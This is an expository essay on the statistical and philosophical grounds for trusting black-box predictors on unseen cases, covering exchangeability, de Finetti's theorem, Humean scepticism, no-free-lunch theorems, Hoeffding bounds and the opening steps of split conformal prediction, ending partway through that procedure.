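# Can the predictions of black-box systems on unseen cases be trusted? The statistical guarantees and their limits

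## What it means to trust a prediction about an unseen case

A predictor is a fixed rule that gives an output for every input, such as a diagnosis for a tissue image or a chance of rain for a weather map. Most predictors in use today come from machine learning, in which a program fits the rule to past cases with known outcomes. People then apply the rule to cases whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers have asked what a good record on the old cases proves about the new ones. Their answers differ, partly because they start from different assumptions and mean different things by trust.

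The question is hardest for a black box, a predictor that people can run but do not analyse from the inside. Sometimes the owner keeps the workings secret. Often people can see the workings but still cannot analyse them. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) write in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook on error bounds for predictive models, that current learning algorithms have mostly proved too difficult to study directly. People must then judge the predictor mainly by its record of right and wrong answers.

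### An example: thirty errors in a thousand images

Suppose a hospital has bought a classifier that labels images of tissue as cancerous or benign. The staff can send it any image and read the label, but they cannot see how the classifier produces it. They gather 1,000 images that the developer never used to build the classifier, ask pathologists for the true diagnoses, and compare these with the classifier's labels. The classifier gets 30 wrong, or 3 per cent. The hospital now wants to use it on next year's patients.

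Trusting the hospital's classifier could mean at least four things, and the 30 errors are much more relevant to some of them than to others. The hospital's managers probably mean that the classifier will be wrong on average about 3 times in 100 over all of next year's patients, provided they are the same sort of patients.

A patient wants to know whether the label on her own image is right, and the classifier's overall error rate can be a poor guide to that. Suppose the classifier mislabels 30 of 1,000 images, including 10 of the 20 that show a rare kind of tissue. Its overall error rate is 3%, but it is wrong on half the images of the rare tissue.

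Another hospital, with a different scanner and older patients, may ask whether it can also expect a 3 per cent error rate. An insurer may care little about any average and want an assurance that the classifier will never make a particular catastrophic error, such as passing an advanced tumour as benign when no doctor will look at the image again. A test on 1,000 images could easily fail to reveal an error that occurs once in 10,000.

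### Loss, risk and the test set

Some notation keeps these claims apart. A case is a pair $(X, Y)$, where $X$ is the input (here the image) and $Y$ is the true outcome (here the diagnosis). Write $f$ for the predictor, so that $f(X)$ is its output. A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on how bad it is to answer $f(X)$ when the truth is $Y$. The simplest choice is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of $f$ is its expected loss on a new case from a stated distribution $P$:

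$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is the error rate. The managers claim that $R_P(f)$ is small, where $P$ is the distribution of patients like those in the test. The patient's claim concerns the probability of an error given her own image, $\mathbb{P}(f(X)\neq Y \mid X=x)$. For the second hospital, the risk is $R_Q(f)$, where the distribution $Q$ may differ from $P$. The insurer's claim concerns the probability of a very large loss, which the mean may barely reflect.

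The choice of loss affects how a system's errors are judged. Suppose a false alarm, which leads to a needless biopsy, has a loss of 1 and a missed cancer has a loss of 50. If the 30 errors consist of 28 false alarms and 2 missed cancers, the average loss over the 1,000 images is 0.128. If they consist of 2 false alarms and 28 missed cancers, the average loss is 1.402, about eleven times as much, although the error rate is still 3 per cent.

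Nobody can compute the risk exactly, because nobody knows $P$. What the hospital has is an average over a test set, that is, over labelled cases that the developer kept out of training:

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(X_i),Y_i) = \frac{30}{1000}.$$

A classifier's average error on its training set, the cases the developer fitted it to, is not a reliable guide to its error on new cases. Barber's tutorial *Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty Without Distributional Assumptions Via Conformal Prediction* points out that an overfitted model can have far larger errors on a new case than on its training data, even when both come from the same distribution. In the extreme case, a predictor that stores every training image with its diagnosis and guesses on all others makes no training errors, but its perfect score gives no information about how it will do on the next patient.

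The predictor is also distinct from the learning method, the procedure that turns a training set into a predictor. If the developer reruns the same method on a larger collection of images, the hospital receives a different predictor from the one that made the 30 errors.

### Independent cases and exchangeable cases

Any conclusion about next year's patients drawn from the 1,000 images requires an assumption that connects the two. The standard assumption is that the cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from the same distribution $P$ and that knowing some of them does not change the probabilities for the others.

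Exchangeability, a weaker assumption than i.i.d., often suffices. *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem* (Kirsch, 2018) gives the usual definition, in which random variables $X_1,\dots,X_N$ are exchangeable if, for every permutation $\pi$ of the numbers 1 to $N$, the reordered list $X_{\pi(1)},\dots,X_{\pi(N)}$ has the same joint distribution as the original. Barber's equivalent definition, perhaps easier to remember, is that every ordering is equally likely given the data without their order. I.i.d. cases are always exchangeable, and the basic theorem of Angelopoulos and colleagues requires only exchangeability, whatever the model.

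Exchangeable cases need not be independent. Suppose an urn holds three red balls and two white ones, and we draw them all one by one without replacement. The probability of drawing red and then white is $\tfrac35\cdot\tfrac24=\tfrac{3}{10}$, and white and then red has the same probability, $\tfrac25\cdot\tfrac34$. Each of the ten possible colour orders of the five balls has probability $\tfrac{1}{10}$, so the draws are exchangeable. Before we see the first ball, the second has a $\tfrac35$ chance of being red, just as the first does. If the first turns out red, that chance drops to $\tfrac12$, and after four draws the colour of the fifth is certain.

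A hospital archive is an urn of this kind. If the staff pick their 1,000 test images at random from 20,000 old ones, the random selection makes those images exchangeable with one more random pick from the archive. Next year's patients are not in the archive, however, so no random draw has made their images exchangeable with the old ones.

Exchangeability can also fail within a single hospital. Barber notes that a time series whose members depend on each other is not exchangeable, even if its overall behaviour never changes. For example, if a bad batch of stain spoils all of one week's slides, the errors cluster together, so their order is informative.

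### De Finetti's theorem

Around 1930 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti found a close link between the two assumptions. Take an infinite sequence of yes-or-no outcomes, for instance whether the classifier errs ($X_i=1$) or not ($X_i=0$) on the first image, the second, and so on without end. If the sequence is exchangeable, its probabilities are those of a two-stage experiment. First, chance picks a number $p$ between 0 and 1 from some distribution $\mu$. Then every outcome comes from an independent toss of a coin that lands "error" with probability $p$. In symbols, as Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, explains, any particular sequence of $n$ outcomes with $h$ errors among them has the probability

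$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n-h}\,p^{h}\;\mu(dp),$$

and the exchangeable sequence determines $\mu$ uniquely. Mathematicians call this a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. De Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, extended the result from yes-or-no outcomes to real numbers, according to *Computable de Finetti measures* (2009).

Kirsch proves the yes-or-no case by studying the share of errors among the first $N$ images, raised to the power $k$. Its expected value is the average, over all lists of $k$ images from the $N$, of the probability that every image on the list is an error. As $N$ grows, lists that repeat an image become a negligible fraction of the total. By exchangeability, every other list has the same probability of being all errors as the first $k$ images. The expected value therefore converges to that probability for each $k$. Because the share of errors always lies between 0 and 1, these limits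 determine a single distribution, $\mu$. This gives the "unknown error rate" $p$ a definite meaning as the share of errors in the long run.

The outcomes in such a mixture are independent only for someone who knows $p$. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to error rates of 2 and 10 per cent. Her probability of an error on the first image is 6 per cent. If that error occurs, the higher rate becomes more plausible, and her probability of an error on the second image rises to about 8.7 per cent. Exchangeability thus allows her to learn from past outcomes, which would not change her predictions if she were already certain of $p$.

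In the urn, by contrast, a red ball makes the next red ball less likely, which no mixture of coin tosses can do. The theorem therefore fails for some finite sequences. *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems* (2023) gives the smallest example, a pair that is either (1, 0) or (0, 1) with probability one half each. The pair is exchangeable, but it is not a mixture, because any coin has some chance of giving the same result twice, so (1, 1) and (0, 0) could not both have probability zero. Still, a mixture approximately describes a few members of a long exchangeable list, so 1,000 images from a very large archive behave almost like i.i.d. draws.

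### Exchangeability as a judgement

For de Finetti, probabilities were a person's expectations. To call a sequence exchangeable was to say that its order made no difference to what that person expected, rather than to state a fact about the images or coins. A forecaster therefore need not believe that a true error rate exists. If she judges that order is irrelevant, then by the theorem she must calculate as if there were such a rate and she were uncertain about it. A statistician who believes in a fixed sampling process can do the same calculations, but he is also making a claim about the hospital that might be false.

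Huttegger contrasts this position with the early work of Rudolf Carnap, who tried to build a logic of induction. Carnap at first treated exchangeability as a requirement of reason. He thought that anyone with no evidence about the order of outcomes ought to assume that the order does not matter. De Finetti held that judging outcomes to be exchangeable requires knowledge of the situation. The hospital's case seems to favour de Finetti, because knowing nothing about next year's scanner gives staff no reason to think it will produce images like this year's.

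Once the forecaster has made the judgement, the record does real work. For a convenient family of distributions $\mu$, the Beta distributions, her probability that the next image is an error is

$$\frac{h+\alpha}{n+\alpha+\beta},$$

where the positive numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ express her opinion before the test and act like imaginary earlier errors and successes. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, which treats all error rates as equally plausible at the start, 30 errors in 1,000 give 31/1002, or 3.1 per cent. A distrustful colleague who starts with $\alpha=\beta=50$ arrives at 80/1100, or 7.3 per cent. If the test had covered 100,000 images with the same share of errors, both would stand within a tenth of a percentage point of 3 per cent.

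Their agreement rests on the shared judgement that the new image is exchangeable with the old ones, and in Huttegger's account this justification is only relative. A person who uses the formula while denying exchangeability is inconsistent, but the theory doesn't require anyone to accept exchangeability. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning*, a 2026 preprint, reasonably counts this as a strength because it makes the assumption behind each objective-looking conclusion explicit, although that assumption can still be wrong.

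De Finetti also allowed for weaker judgements, such as partial exchangeability, in which order is irrelevant within each of several groups but not across them. Huttegger's examples are two different coins, and the men and women in a medical trial. The forecaster might treat images from the old scanner as exchangeable with each other, and do the same for images from the new scanner, with a separate error rate for each group. The 30 errors are then evidence about the new scanner only to the extent that she already thought the two rates were related.

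### Four views of the record

People have taken four broad positions on what the 30 errors show about new cases. The sceptical view is that past success alone proves nothing about them. It goes back to David Hume's argument that no reasoning from experience can show that the future will resemble the past. The statistical view is that the record supports a bound on the average error, with a margin calculated from the size of the test, if the new cases come from the same source as the old. The sequential view is that, without any assumption about the source of the cases, one can guarantee only that a forecaster's total loss will not much exceed that of the best of a fixed list of competitors. The fourth view is that trust requires knowledge of the subject or of the model's workings, such as which features of diseased tissue the classifier responds to and why they occur with the disease.

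## The sceptical view: past success alone proves nothing about new cases

The sceptic claims that the 1,000 old images cannot establish the assumption the hospital needs to infer how well the tissue classifier will work on new ones. He is not predicting that the classifier will fail on the new images.

### Hume's dilemma

The Scottish philosopher David Hume published the classic argument in 1739–40 and returned to it in 1748. Anyone who predicts new cases from old ones assumes that the new will resemble the old. Hume asked what could justify this assumption and considered two kinds of argument for it.

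A deductive argument, whose conclusion must be true if its premises are, cannot show from past success alone that a classifier will succeed on new cases. The classifier could be right on 970 of 1,000 images this year and wrong on every image next year without any contradiction. Claiming only that it will probably do well does not help. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) point out in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, we can also suppose without contradiction that it will *probably* do badly.

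It is circular to justify induction by its past success. The argument is that predictions based on the past have mostly come true, so they will probably continue to do so. This assumes that past success is a guide to future success, which is what Hume wanted someone to justify. A gambler who always bets on a reversal could defend his method in the same circular way, because it has failed so far and, by his own rule, is therefore about to succeed.

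*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues that a procedure for checking whether an assumption about the future is adequate would not escape the problem, because the procedure would itself rest on choices that need checking.

The philosopher Elliott Sober thought that Hume had made a logical slip. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it does not follow that they all need the same one, the uniformity of nature. The hospital has to assume only that its scanners, stains and patients will stay much the same. John Norton develops a similar idea in his material theory of induction, in which particular facts about a subject justify each inference. These smaller assumptions are easier to discuss and sometimes easier to check. But as Sterkenburg and Grünwald note, each still needs support from earlier observations, so an endless regress may replace the circularity Hume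 identified.

### Goodman's riddle

In 1954 the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that even people who grant that the future will resemble the past still have to decide in which respects it will.

Goodman invented the word "grue" to show this. A thing is grue if someone first examines it before some future date $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The rules "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but they give different predictions for any emerald first examined after $t$.

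The hospital could face the same choice. Suppose all 1,000 of its test images came from the old scanner, and every image with crowded cell nuclei showed cancer. The rule that crowded nuclei indicate cancer fits these images. So does the rule that they indicate cancer in images from the old scanner and healthy tissue in images from any other. The images therefore give no reason to prefer either rule.

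Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed as artificial just because its definition mentions a date. He defined "bleen" to apply to things that are blue if examined before $t$ and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define a green thing as one that is grue if examined before $t$ and bleen otherwise, so their definition of "green" would mention a date. Goodman preferred the words that people had long used in successful predictions. This describes how people choose between rules, but a sceptic will see it as just another appeal to past success.

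### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s the computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer expressed such doubts mathematically, in results now known as the no-free-lunch theorems.

Suppose an image has just three yes-or-no features: crowded nuclei, irregular glands and dividing cells, so there are $2^3=8$ possible inputs. Each has a fixed true label, C for cancerous or B for benign, and the hospital has learned the labels of five. The other three inputs can be labelled in eight ways, all consistent with what the hospital has seen. The table gives the errors of two predictors on these three inputs.

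| True labels of the unseen inputs | Errors of a predictor that answers C, C, C | Errors of a predictor that answers C, B, B |
|---|---|---|
| C, C, C | 0 | 2 |
| C, C, B | 1 | 1 |
| C, B, C | 1 | 1 |
| C, B, B | 2 | 0 |
| B, C, C | 1 | 3 |
| B, C, B | 2 | 2 |
| B, B, C | 2 | 2 |
| B, B, B | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Any other set of three answers also averages 1.5 errors, because each answer is right in four of the eight rows and wrong in the other four. The average is the same whether the predictor studied the five known labels carefully, ignored them, or reversed every pattern in them.

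The general theorem has the same form. Let $A$ be a learning method, $S$ a training set that leaves out some of the possible inputs, and $L_{\text{unseen}}$ the error rate on the inputs left out. If $f^*$, the true labelling, comes from the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$, which gives every possible labelling the same probability, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{f^*\sim\,\mathcal{U}}\big[L_{\text{unseen}}(A(S))\big]=\tfrac12 .$$

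*A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (Schaffer, 1994) described the result as a trade-off in which good performance in some situations comes with equally bad performance in others. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) found that, loosely speaking, any method beats any other on "as many" labellings as the other beats it.

Wolpert gives the example of cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods. A scientist trains each candidate method on part of the data, counts its errors on the rest, and adopts the method with the fewest. Averaged over all possible labellings, a scientist who adopted the method with the most errors would do just as well on unseen inputs. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, regards cross-validation as a formal version of the scientific method and doubts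 that any scientist would prefer the reverse. He claims that the preference for cross-validation rests on an assumption about the world that nobody has written down.

He also applies the theorem to track records. In his example, Professor Smith's algorithms have beaten Professor Jones's on most past problems. One observer predicts that Smith will stay ahead, and another that Jones will now overtake him. The second observer does better in as many possible universes as the first. The hospital's record has the same structure if we label each image by whether the classifier gets it wrong. For every way of continuing the record with few errors, there is another with many, in which the errors and correct answers are swapped.

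The equality depends on the loss function. Wolpert noted in a 1995 working paper that, with squared loss, some methods have an advantage before any data come in. For example, if the outcomes 0 and 1 are equally likely, a forecast of ½ always has a loss of ¼, while a forecast of 0 or 1 has an average loss of ½. But this advantage comes from cautious guessing and would be the same if the forecaster had never looked at the data.

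### A version for independent draws

The problem remains even when new cases can repeat inputs from the training set. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), a standard textbook, gives a version in which the training cases and the new case are i.i.d. For any method that learns yes-or-no labels from $m$ cases, where $m$ is less than half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution on which some predictor makes no errors, yet the method has a probability of at least 1/7 of producing a predictor with an error rate of at least 1/8.

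The proof uses $2m$ inputs, all equally likely. A training set of $m$ draws contains at most half of them. On the others the method can only guess, so over all labellings it gets half of them wrong on average. Its average risk is therefore at least $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac14$, and there must be at least one labelling for which its expected risk is that high. Now let $q$ be the probability, for that labelling, that the risk comes out at 1/8 or more. Since risk never exceeds 1,

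$$\tfrac14\;\le\; q\cdot 1+(1-q)\cdot\tfrac18, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q\ge\tfrac17 .$$

The condition on $m$ almost always holds in practice. A black-and-white image of only 100 pixels has $2^{100}$ possible forms, about $10^{30}$, and no dataset will contain half of them.

This theorem shows that no learning method succeeds on every problem that some method can solve. It is weaker than Wolpert's theorem because it does not imply that all methods are equal. But it is harder to dismiss, because it does not assume that all labellings are equally likely; averaging over them is only a step in the proof.

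### Putnam's diagonal argument

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam had reached a similar conclusion in 1963, when he attacked Carnap's logic of induction. Putnam's version needs no probabilities. Let $m$ be a computer program that reads a string of zeros and ones and predicts the next digit. Build a sequence by running $m$ at every step and writing down the opposite of its prediction:

$$x_{n+1}=1-m(x_1,\dots,x_n).$$

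The program is wrong every time, by construction. The sequence is still regular, in the sense that another program can compute it by running $m$ and reversing each prediction. For example, if $m$ predicts whichever digit has been more common so far, and 0 when there is a tie, it is defeated by the simple alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

A second program can improve on $m$ by predicting Putnam's sequence while the digits match it and switching to $m$'s predictions as soon as they don't. It eventually predicts correctly every sequence that $m$ does, as well as Putnam's. But Putnam's construction also works against the second program, so, as he put it, "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine" (quoted in Belot 2020, *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*). Since no program can succeed on every sequence, the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, in his work on meta-induction, defends the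 more modest aim of matching the best available competitor.

Belot shows that such failures are common. If a predictor eventually stops making mistakes on a sequence, its own outputs determine everything after the last mistake, so a finite opening string fixes the whole sequence. One could number all finite strings 1, 2, 3 and so on, and therefore list every sequence the predictor learns. No such list can contain all infinite sequences, so the predictor fails on incomparably more sequences than it learns.

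One well-known attempt to get round Putnam's argument uses a predictor that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It combines all computable hypotheses and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents it as proof that general learning is possible in any environment that has some structure. The predictor does eventually learn Putnam's sequences, but only because it is not itself computable. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, uses a generalised form of Putnam's argument to show that it cannot meet two weaker computability requirements that one might set for a universal predictor.

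### Whether equal weights are neutral

The table's average of 1.5 errors counts all eight rows equally, which amounts to assuming that a fair coin toss decides each unseen label. Coin tosses do not depend on earlier results, so the five known labels could not help predict the unseen ones. Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995) accepted Schaffer's law as mathematics but held, in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, that his way of adding up performance is relevant only in a uniformly random universe.

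A forecaster who knows nothing may naturally give all possibilities equal weight, but she can do this in more than one way. Suppose she expects three exchangeable outcomes, each a success or a failure. If she gives all eight sequences the same probability, then after two successes her probability of a third is still ½. If she instead treats all long-run success rates as equally plausible, three successes get probability ¼, and two successes followed by a failure get 1/12. After two successes, her probability of a third is then ¾. She could claim to have no prior opinion in either case, but she learns from experience only in the second. In the first, in de Finetti's terms, she is already certain that the long-run rate is ½.

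Wolpert replies that he uses the uniform distribution only as a tool for comparing methods, and that the theorems hold whether or not anyone believes in it. Even if the true distribution over labellings is far from uniform, it might differ in a way that hurts a given method. A method does well only if it suits the true distribution. He also proves that all methods perform equally when averaged over all possible distributions. In his view, anyone who recommends a method must therefore argue that the world is of the kind that suits it.

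The second theorem, however, has the same weakness as the first. Wolpert gives equal weight to all distributions over labellings, and by symmetry their average is the uniform distribution. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this only moves the unexplained assumption from labellings to distributions over labellings, and that Wolpert has as much to justify as his opponents. Their objection to the claim that all methods are equivalent seems right, but Wolpert is right that merely calling the world non-uniform does not justify any particular method.

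### Whether the starting assumption wears off

A Bayesian might hope that with enough data the initial weights cease to matter. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem to this effect, often called the merging of opinions. Let $P$ and $Q$ be two people's probabilities for an infinite sequence of outcomes, and suppose that whatever has probability zero for $P$ also has probability zero for $Q$. Then, with probability one according to $Q$,

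$$\sup_{E}\big|P(E\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)-Q(E\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\big|\to 0,$$

where $E$ ranges over all events, including those in the distant future. The quantity on the left is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If $Q$ is the distribution that really generates the data, then $P$'s forecasts become accurate about the whole future. This gives a Bayesian something that the no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out, namely a reason to expect that people with quite different starting points will learn the same thing.

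The condition about zero probabilities still allows for scepticism, however. A person who gives "all emeralds are grue" a probability of zero will never come to believe it, whatever she sees. If she and a colleague both give each rule some positive probability, the theorem implies that they will come to agree, but only after date $t$, when the first new emerald shows which rule is false. The theorem puts no limit on how long agreement takes, so the hospital cannot use it to judge whether 1,000 images are enough.

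Belot objects that when a Bayesian is certain in advance, "with probability one", that her opinions will converge to the truth, she calculates that certainty from her own starting probabilities. He asks how common success is without relying on those probabilities. He proves that for any forecasting method, the data sources it learns by Blackwell and Dubins's standard form a "meagre" set, a topological term for a set that is small in a certain sense.

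Belot describes a game that illustrates this for sequences. Two players take turns adding strings of digits, of any finite length, to a growing sequence. The first player wants the infinite result to belong to some set, and the second wants to keep it out. The set is meagre exactly when the second player has a strategy that always wins. The set of sequences on which a predictor's error rate shrinks to zero is meagre, because the second player can win by adding, at every turn, enough digits that contradict the predictor to push its error rate above one half.

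A Bayesian can fairly reply that a meagre set need not be improbable. Judged by the same game, the sequences in which the share of ones settles to any fixed value are also a meagre set, yet repeated tosses of a coin produce such a sequence with probability one. Belot's measure of size, like equal weights on labellings, is therefore one choice among several. His result still shows that the Bayesian's confidence in her own success depends on the probabilities she started with.

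### Methods that take a model as input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that the no-free-lunch theorems leave more room for justifying learning methods than people usually suppose. The theorems treat a learning method as purely data-driven, meaning that it takes in only data and produces a predictor. Any such method must have a built-in bias towards some patterns, and one can always ask what justifies that bias. But many standard methods also need a model, either a set of candidate rules or a set of prior probabilities, which the user supplies for each problem. In these model-dependent methods, most of the bias is in the model.

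Their main example is empirical risk minimisation, which picks from a set $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate rules the one with the fewest errors on the training data. If the set is finite and the $n$ training cases are i.i.d., the expected risk of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best rule in the set by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{F}|}{2n}} .$$

With 1,000 candidate rules and 1,000 cases, this is about 6 percentage points. A method that picks the rule with the most training errors comes equally close to the worst rule in the set. This is a good reason to prefer picking the rule with the fewest training errors, whenever the set of rules is not too large for the data. The same reasoning favours cross-validation over choosing the model that scores worst in it.

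Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that this is consistent with Wolpert's theorem, under which both methods have an average error of one half on unseen inputs. If all labellings are equally likely and there are far more possible inputs than training cases, the best and worst rules in the set will both have error rates close to one half, so it hardly matters which one a method picks. In such cases the perverse method can do better only when no rule in the set is much better than guessing.

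The justification is conditional. If the hospital's supplier has reason to think that some rule in the set is good, it has reason to trust the rule that the method selects. Whether the set contains a good rule depends on the tissue, and any answer will rest on earlier observations. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say in a 2021 talk that they have not solved Hume's problem. They also doubt that neural networks fit neatly into their scheme, because it is hard to say where the model ends and the method begins. This is a serious limitation here because many black boxes are neural networks.

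### Why the theorems do not undermine a test of one fixed predictor

The textbook theorem does not cover the hospital's test, because it concerns a method that has to work out labels from a training set, and a distribution that defeats one method may not defeat another. The classifier was already fixed when the hospital drew its test images. Whatever the true labelling is, this classifier has a definite error rate on the distribution of images, and each random test image has exactly that probability of being misclassified. If the rate were one half, the test would have produced about 500 errors, and the probability of 30 or fewer would have been below 1 in $10^{240}$. This calculation does not require any assumption about which labellings are likely.

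Yet if all labellings are equally likely, the classifier's expected error rate on images outside the test set is still one half, even after it has classified 970 test images correctly. Both results are correct. Someone who gives all labellings equal weight is practically certain before the test that it will show about 500 errors. If it shows 30, she has to attribute this to an extremely unlikely coincidence, because she assumed from the start that there was no pattern for the classifier to capture.

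Wolpert's subtler objection is that error bounds in learning theory typically treat the labelling as fixed and average over the samples that might have been drawn, whereas in practice people know the sample but not the labelling. The hospital can calculate that a test like this one rarely misleads, but it needs prior probabilities for the labellings to conclude that *this* test probably did not mislead. The logic is sound, and Bayesian and other statisticians have long disagreed about whether such a step is necessary.

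In this example, though, almost any prior leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the hospital's statistician starts with a probability of one in a billion that the classifier has an error rate of 3 per cent, and otherwise believes that the labels are coin tosses. After 30 errors in 1,000 independent draws, the odds in favour of 3 per cent are more than $10^{230}$ to 1. Only someone who gave every low error rate a prior probability of zero, or extremely close to it, would remain unconvinced.

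Hume's argument is harder to answer, because these calculations assume that next year's images come from the same distribution as the test images. In a grue-like world, the labels would follow one pattern until 31 December and the opposite pattern afterwards. The classifier would make the same 30 errors in this year's test and get about 97 per cent of next year's images wrong. The hospital could not tell whether it was in this world or an ordinary one, however many more of this year's images it tested.

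## The statistical view: average performance can be bounded if new cases are drawn like old ones

Holders of the statistical view assume, without trying to refute Hume, that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Under this assumption, the hospital can put limits on its classifier's error rate and attach to each new prediction a set of outcomes that has a stated chance of containing the true one. It can do both without knowing anything about tissue or how the classifier works inside.

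The view grew out of statistical learning theory, which the mathematician Vladimir Vapnik helped to found. The philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni brought that theory into the philosophical debate about induction. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their colleagues developed conformal prediction, the method that produces the sets of outcomes. Statisticians such as Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès have since extended it.

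Barber gives a practical reason for wanting guarantees that hold for every distribution. If a method is valid only under certain assumptions, an analyst will want to test them. But the test may detect violations only if a further assumption holds, which then needs its own test. A distribution-free guarantee avoids this regress because it requires no assumptions about the data except how the cases were sampled.

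The hospital can sometimes make that assumption true. If the staff pick a random tenth of next year's images and have pathologists label them, those images are exchangeable with the other nine tenths, even if the scanner or the patients have changed. The staff must wait until next year's images exist, but they then get a useful bound on the system's average performance on the unlabelled nine tenths.

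### Bounding the error rate from a test set

The classifier's loss on the $i$-th test image is $L_i=\ell(f(X_i),Y_i)$. The developer fixed $f$ before the staff drew the images, so if the images are i.i.d., the losses are too. Each loss lies between 0 and 1 and has expected value $R(f)$, the risk. Estimating the risk therefore means estimating the mean of a distribution from 1,000 independent draws.

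In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published a bound on how far an average of this kind can stray. For any positive number $s$,

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\hat R-R\ge\varepsilon\big)\;\le\; e^{-sn\varepsilon}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{s(L_i-R)}\big]\;\le\; e^{-sn\varepsilon+ns^2/8}.$$

The first step applies Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds $t$ times its mean with probability at most $1/t$, to the exponential of the summed deviations. Independence then turns the mean of a product into a product of means. The second step uses the limits on the loss, since no variable confined to an interval of length 1 can make the expectation larger than $e^{s^2/8}$. Choosing $s=4\varepsilon$ makes the right-hand side as small as possible, namely $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The same argument covers deviations in the other direction, so

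$$\mathbb{P}\big(|\hat R-R|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\alpha$ and solving gives a margin of $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln(2/\alpha)/(2n)}$. For 1,000 images and 95 per cent confidence, this is 4.3 percentage points. If the system makes 30 errors on these images, the hospital can say that the error rate is at most 7.3 per cent. The lower limit is below zero.

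When each answer is either right or wrong, we can calculate a much better interval, because the number of errors has exactly a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 1,000 tosses of a biased coin. The upper limit is the error rate at which 30 or fewer errors would have a probability of 2.5 per cent, and the lower limit is the rate at which 30 or more would have that probability. The interval runs from about 2.0 to 4.3 per cent.

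Hoeffding's interval is wider because it must hold for every distribution of losses between 0 and 1, including the most variable one, in which half the losses are 0 and half are 1. The standard deviation of a single loss is 0.5 in that case, but only 0.17 when the error rate is 3 per cent. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025), a paper on numerical integration, describes Hoeffding's interval as valid but sometimes quite conservative.

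The exact method does not apply when some errors count more than others. In the earlier example of 28 false alarms and 2 missed cancers, if each false alarm has a loss of 1 and each missed cancer a loss of 50, the average loss is 0.128. Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to the range of the loss, so it becomes 50 times as large and the upper limit is about 2.3. Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil's "empirical Bernstein" interval takes account of how much the observed losses vary, which lowers the limit to about 0.85. That is still more than six times the observed average, because most of the average comes from the two missed cancers, and two events are too few to estimate their rate precisely.

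Statisticians are still looking for better intervals. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data* (2026) studies an interval that is as narrow as possible in the limit of large samples, although another valid method can improve on it. The interval remains valid when the losses are not identically distributed, provided they are independent and have the same mean.

The 95 per cent in all these intervals describes the procedure that produces them. If many hospitals each drew a fresh test set and did the same calculation, at least 95 per cent of them would get an interval containing the true error rate.

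### Why the predictor's complexity plays no part

Neither calculation uses any fact about how the classifier works. The proofs concern only its 1,000 losses, so they apply equally to a neural network with a trillion parameters and to a rule that a pathologist could write on a card. The interval is valid even for the predictor that memorises its training images and guesses on all others, although it would then lie around 50 per cent.

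Complexity matters when someone uses the same cases to choose a predictor and to judge it. The earlier bound for empirical risk minimisation contains the term $\ln|\mathcal F|$ because, among many bad rules, a few will look good on the training data by luck. Bounds calculated from training data have to allow for this in some way. The hospital's test does not have to, because the developer had chosen a single rule before the test.

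### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The staff can't tell from an error rate of 3 per cent which images the classifier is more likely to get wrong. Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a prediction set, a set or interval of outcomes meant to contain the true one with a stated probability. A large set indicates that the prediction is uncertain.

Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik published an early version in 1998, in a paper whose opening Barber reproduces. They started from the support vector machine, a type of classifier that Vapnik had helped invent. It worked very well in practice, but users had no practical way to estimate how accurate its predictions were, because the most relevant theorem bounded the probability of an error by a quantity that depended on the unknown distribution of the data.

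The simplest modern version, split conformal prediction, dates from 2002. It needs a finished predictor and a calibration set of $n$ labelled cases that the developer kept out of training. The user also chooses $\alpha$, the acceptable probability that the prediction set will omit the true label.

1. Choose a score $s(x,y)$, a number that is larger the worse the outcome $y$ fits the predictor's output for $x$. Make this choice before looking at the calibration cases.
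2. Compute the score $S_i=s(X_i,Y_i)$ of every calibration case and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
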